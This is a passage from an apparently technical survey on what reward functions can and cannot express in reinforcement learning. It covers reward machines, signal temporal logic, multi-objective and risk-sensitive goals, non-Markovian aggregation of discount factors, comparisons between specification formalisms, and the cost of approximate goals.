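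On a 41 by 41 grid, the agent found the shortest route to a single target. With two or three targets in order, it settled on worse behaviour until Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 or 100,000. They leave the cause to future work, but it may be that the penalty jumps when the agent reaches one target and the next becomes active. If the agent is next to target A, and the next target, B, is 20 steps beyond A, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the total penalty is about 101 for entering A and walking to B, but only about 15 for pacing back and forth beside A forever. A reward meant to guide the agent to A can therefore make it better for the agent never to enter.

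Signal temporal logic adds real-valued measurements and time limits to temporal logic. For example, a designer can require a signal to rise above 3, later fall below −3, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps each time, and always stay between −6 and 6. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate such rules into an automaton with a clock. Each new deadline can start another copy of the clock, so the agent's memory is a list of clock readings and their corresponding stages.

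This list can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap its length and treat any deadline that no longer fits as a failure. They state that a policy with the maximum return of 1 is certain to satisfy the rule. In simulations, their agents learned faster and satisfied long rules more often than agents that received a record of past states.

The logic also measures the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that maximising the average margin can favour policies that often fail. For example, a policy with a margin of 10 in a tenth of its runs and −1 in the rest averages 0.1, which beats a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.05. They therefore maximise the probability of success. To give the agent some reason to keep a safe distance from a limit, they calculate this probability as if the measurements contained noise, so a signal just inside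 the limit counts as only partly inside.

### What an average score leaves out

Whatever memory an agent has, a reward on the product MDP gives each run a score, and the agent maximises the average. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start, follows one policy with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. If the two policies have expected returns $V_1$ and $V_2$, the combination has

$$p\,V_1 + (1-p)\,V_2$$

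This can never be higher than the better of the two. Some goals require the combination to be better than both.

Skalse and Abate studied three classes of tasks that Markov rewards mostly can't express, including multi-objective tasks, in which the agent balances several expected returns. They proved that a Markov reward can rank policies correctly only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of these returns. The product MDP is also an MDP, so the theorem applies there too.

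For example, suppose a robot has one meal and two people to feed, and the designer wants to maximize the worse-off person's expected share. If the robot always feeds the same person, the other's expected share is 0. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, each person's expected share is one half. But no reward can make the coin toss better than both always feeding the first person and always feeding the second, because its expected return is the average of theirs. Memory does help if the robot has many meals and the designer cares about what each person actually receives. The state can then record each person's share so far, and the final reward can equal the smaller share.

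Their second class is risk-sensitive tasks, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a designer can represent caution by maximising the average square root of the return instead. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward achieves this across all sequences of states and actions when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. The reason is that the right choice can depend on how much the agent has already earned:

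| Return so far | Average square root, safe choice | Average square root, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.247 | 10.268 |

If the goal is to maximize the expected square root of the final return, an agent with nothing so far should take the 5, while an agent with 100 should gamble. Memory can express this goal. If the state records the return so far, the reward for each step can be the increase in its square root, and these increases add up to the square root of the final return. With discounting, the state also has to record the time so that the reward can cancel the discount. Because the return can take a great many values, a finite automaton would have to round it.

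Modal tasks, the remaining class, depend on what the agent could have done, as in "always be able to return to the start". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not walk through a door that locks behind it. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state with no way back. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works in all environments, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no difference to the ranking of policies. Remembering the past doesn't change this, because the agent could walk through the same door in two buildings, with the same history, and be able to return to the start in only one of them.

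The agent needs information about how its environment works, and successor features could supply some of it. If the agent has stored an optimal policy for going to the start, and "reached the start" is a feature, the forecast for that feature is positive wherever the agent can get back. A designer could use this forecast as an event detector, but it would be only as reliable as the agent's learning.

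### Combining different time preferences

Even goals that are each Markovian can require memory when a designer combines them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

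| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But the agent faces the same choice with the same values every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this is a general problem. If the goals can have different discount factors, no Markovian combination of them satisfies a short list of conditions. The most important are that the agent doesn't change its mind about a plan just because time has passed, and that it is indifferent between two options that are equally good under every goal.

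Memory is enough here too, if the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after every step. The state then needs one extra number per goal. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth $0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68$, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that the preferences of the first day control all later behaviour. Pitis suggests gradually reducing the influence of earlier preferences, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

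### No formalism contains all the others

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying a goal. One formalism contains another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. Reward machines contain Markov rewards. But neither reward machines nor LTL contain the other, and the same is true of reward machines and average reward, which counts only the long-run average reward per step:

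| Formalism | A ranking it can express | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Three certain routes, the shortest first | Whether the agent will ever reach A |
| LTL | Whether the agent will ever reach A | Three certain routes, the shortest first |
| Average reward | How often the agent visits A in the long run | Differences that appear only early in a run |

The top right entry holds even though a reward machine can easily reward reaching A. Suppose an agent waits next to A and enters with probability $p$ at each step. For any positive $p$, it is certain to enter eventually, so LTL ranks all these policies equally and above $p=0$. A discounted return cannot match this ranking, because it falls smoothly towards 0 as $p$ does, whereas the ranking requires the same return for every positive $p$ and a sudden drop at $p=0$. LTL, in turn, can sort guaranteed outcomes into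 at most two groups, because a formula is either true or false of a run.

They also examined the most general kind of average score, in which any function may assign a number to each complete run. This covers every reward on a product MDP, however large its memory, but it can't express "follow this route with probability at least one half, and beyond that it doesn't matter". The average changes linearly with the probability, so it can't increase up to one half and then stay level. The 95% goal fails for the same reason. A formalism that applies a threshold to the expected return can express such goals, but it can't express everything that reward machines can.

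Some of the 17 formalisms are at least as expressive as most of the others, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that agents can't optimise any of these more expressive ones efficiently in general. They consider only memoryless policies, so some of their results may not hold for agents with memory.

### Is an approximate goal good enough?

A reward may be good enough in practice without expressing the goal exactly. If the value a substitute reward assigns to every policy is within $\delta$ of the true value, the best policy under the substitute is at most $2\delta$ worse than the true best.

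Some experiments support the reply. Episodes are finite, so a capped counter can be exact for every run that occurs. In the mazes, agents that read one symbol of the stack did better than agents that read all of it. Varricchione and colleagues also trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. The agents that used options eventually completed the longer task consistently.

But the result depends on how close the approximation is, as it did for Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's boxes and triangles. A counter that is too small gives wrong results once the count exceeds its limit. For the robot with one meal, the closest approximation by an expected reward is a constant. Every policy then earns the same reward, so the robot may always feed the same person.

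In that case, it is better to make the final choice outside the reward. The robot's successor features give each person's expected share under its two stored policies, and a separate calculation gives the best mix, which is to use each policy half the time. The same approach works for a required success rate. If a fast route succeeds 90% of the time and a slow one 99%, an agent that needs 95% can take the slow route in five runs out of nine. More generally, for a goal such as maximizing the smallest share, some mixture of policies from a convex coverage set is optimal. GPI doesn't find this mixture by itself, because it compares policies under one set of weights at a time.

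We have little evidence on how much is lost when a typical goal is approximated. Skalse and Abate leave open whether one can bound the loss from replacing several objectives with a single reward, and Pitis leaves the cost of Markovian approximations to future work. Most of the successful experiments used small simulated tasks whose designers knew in advance how much memory was needed.
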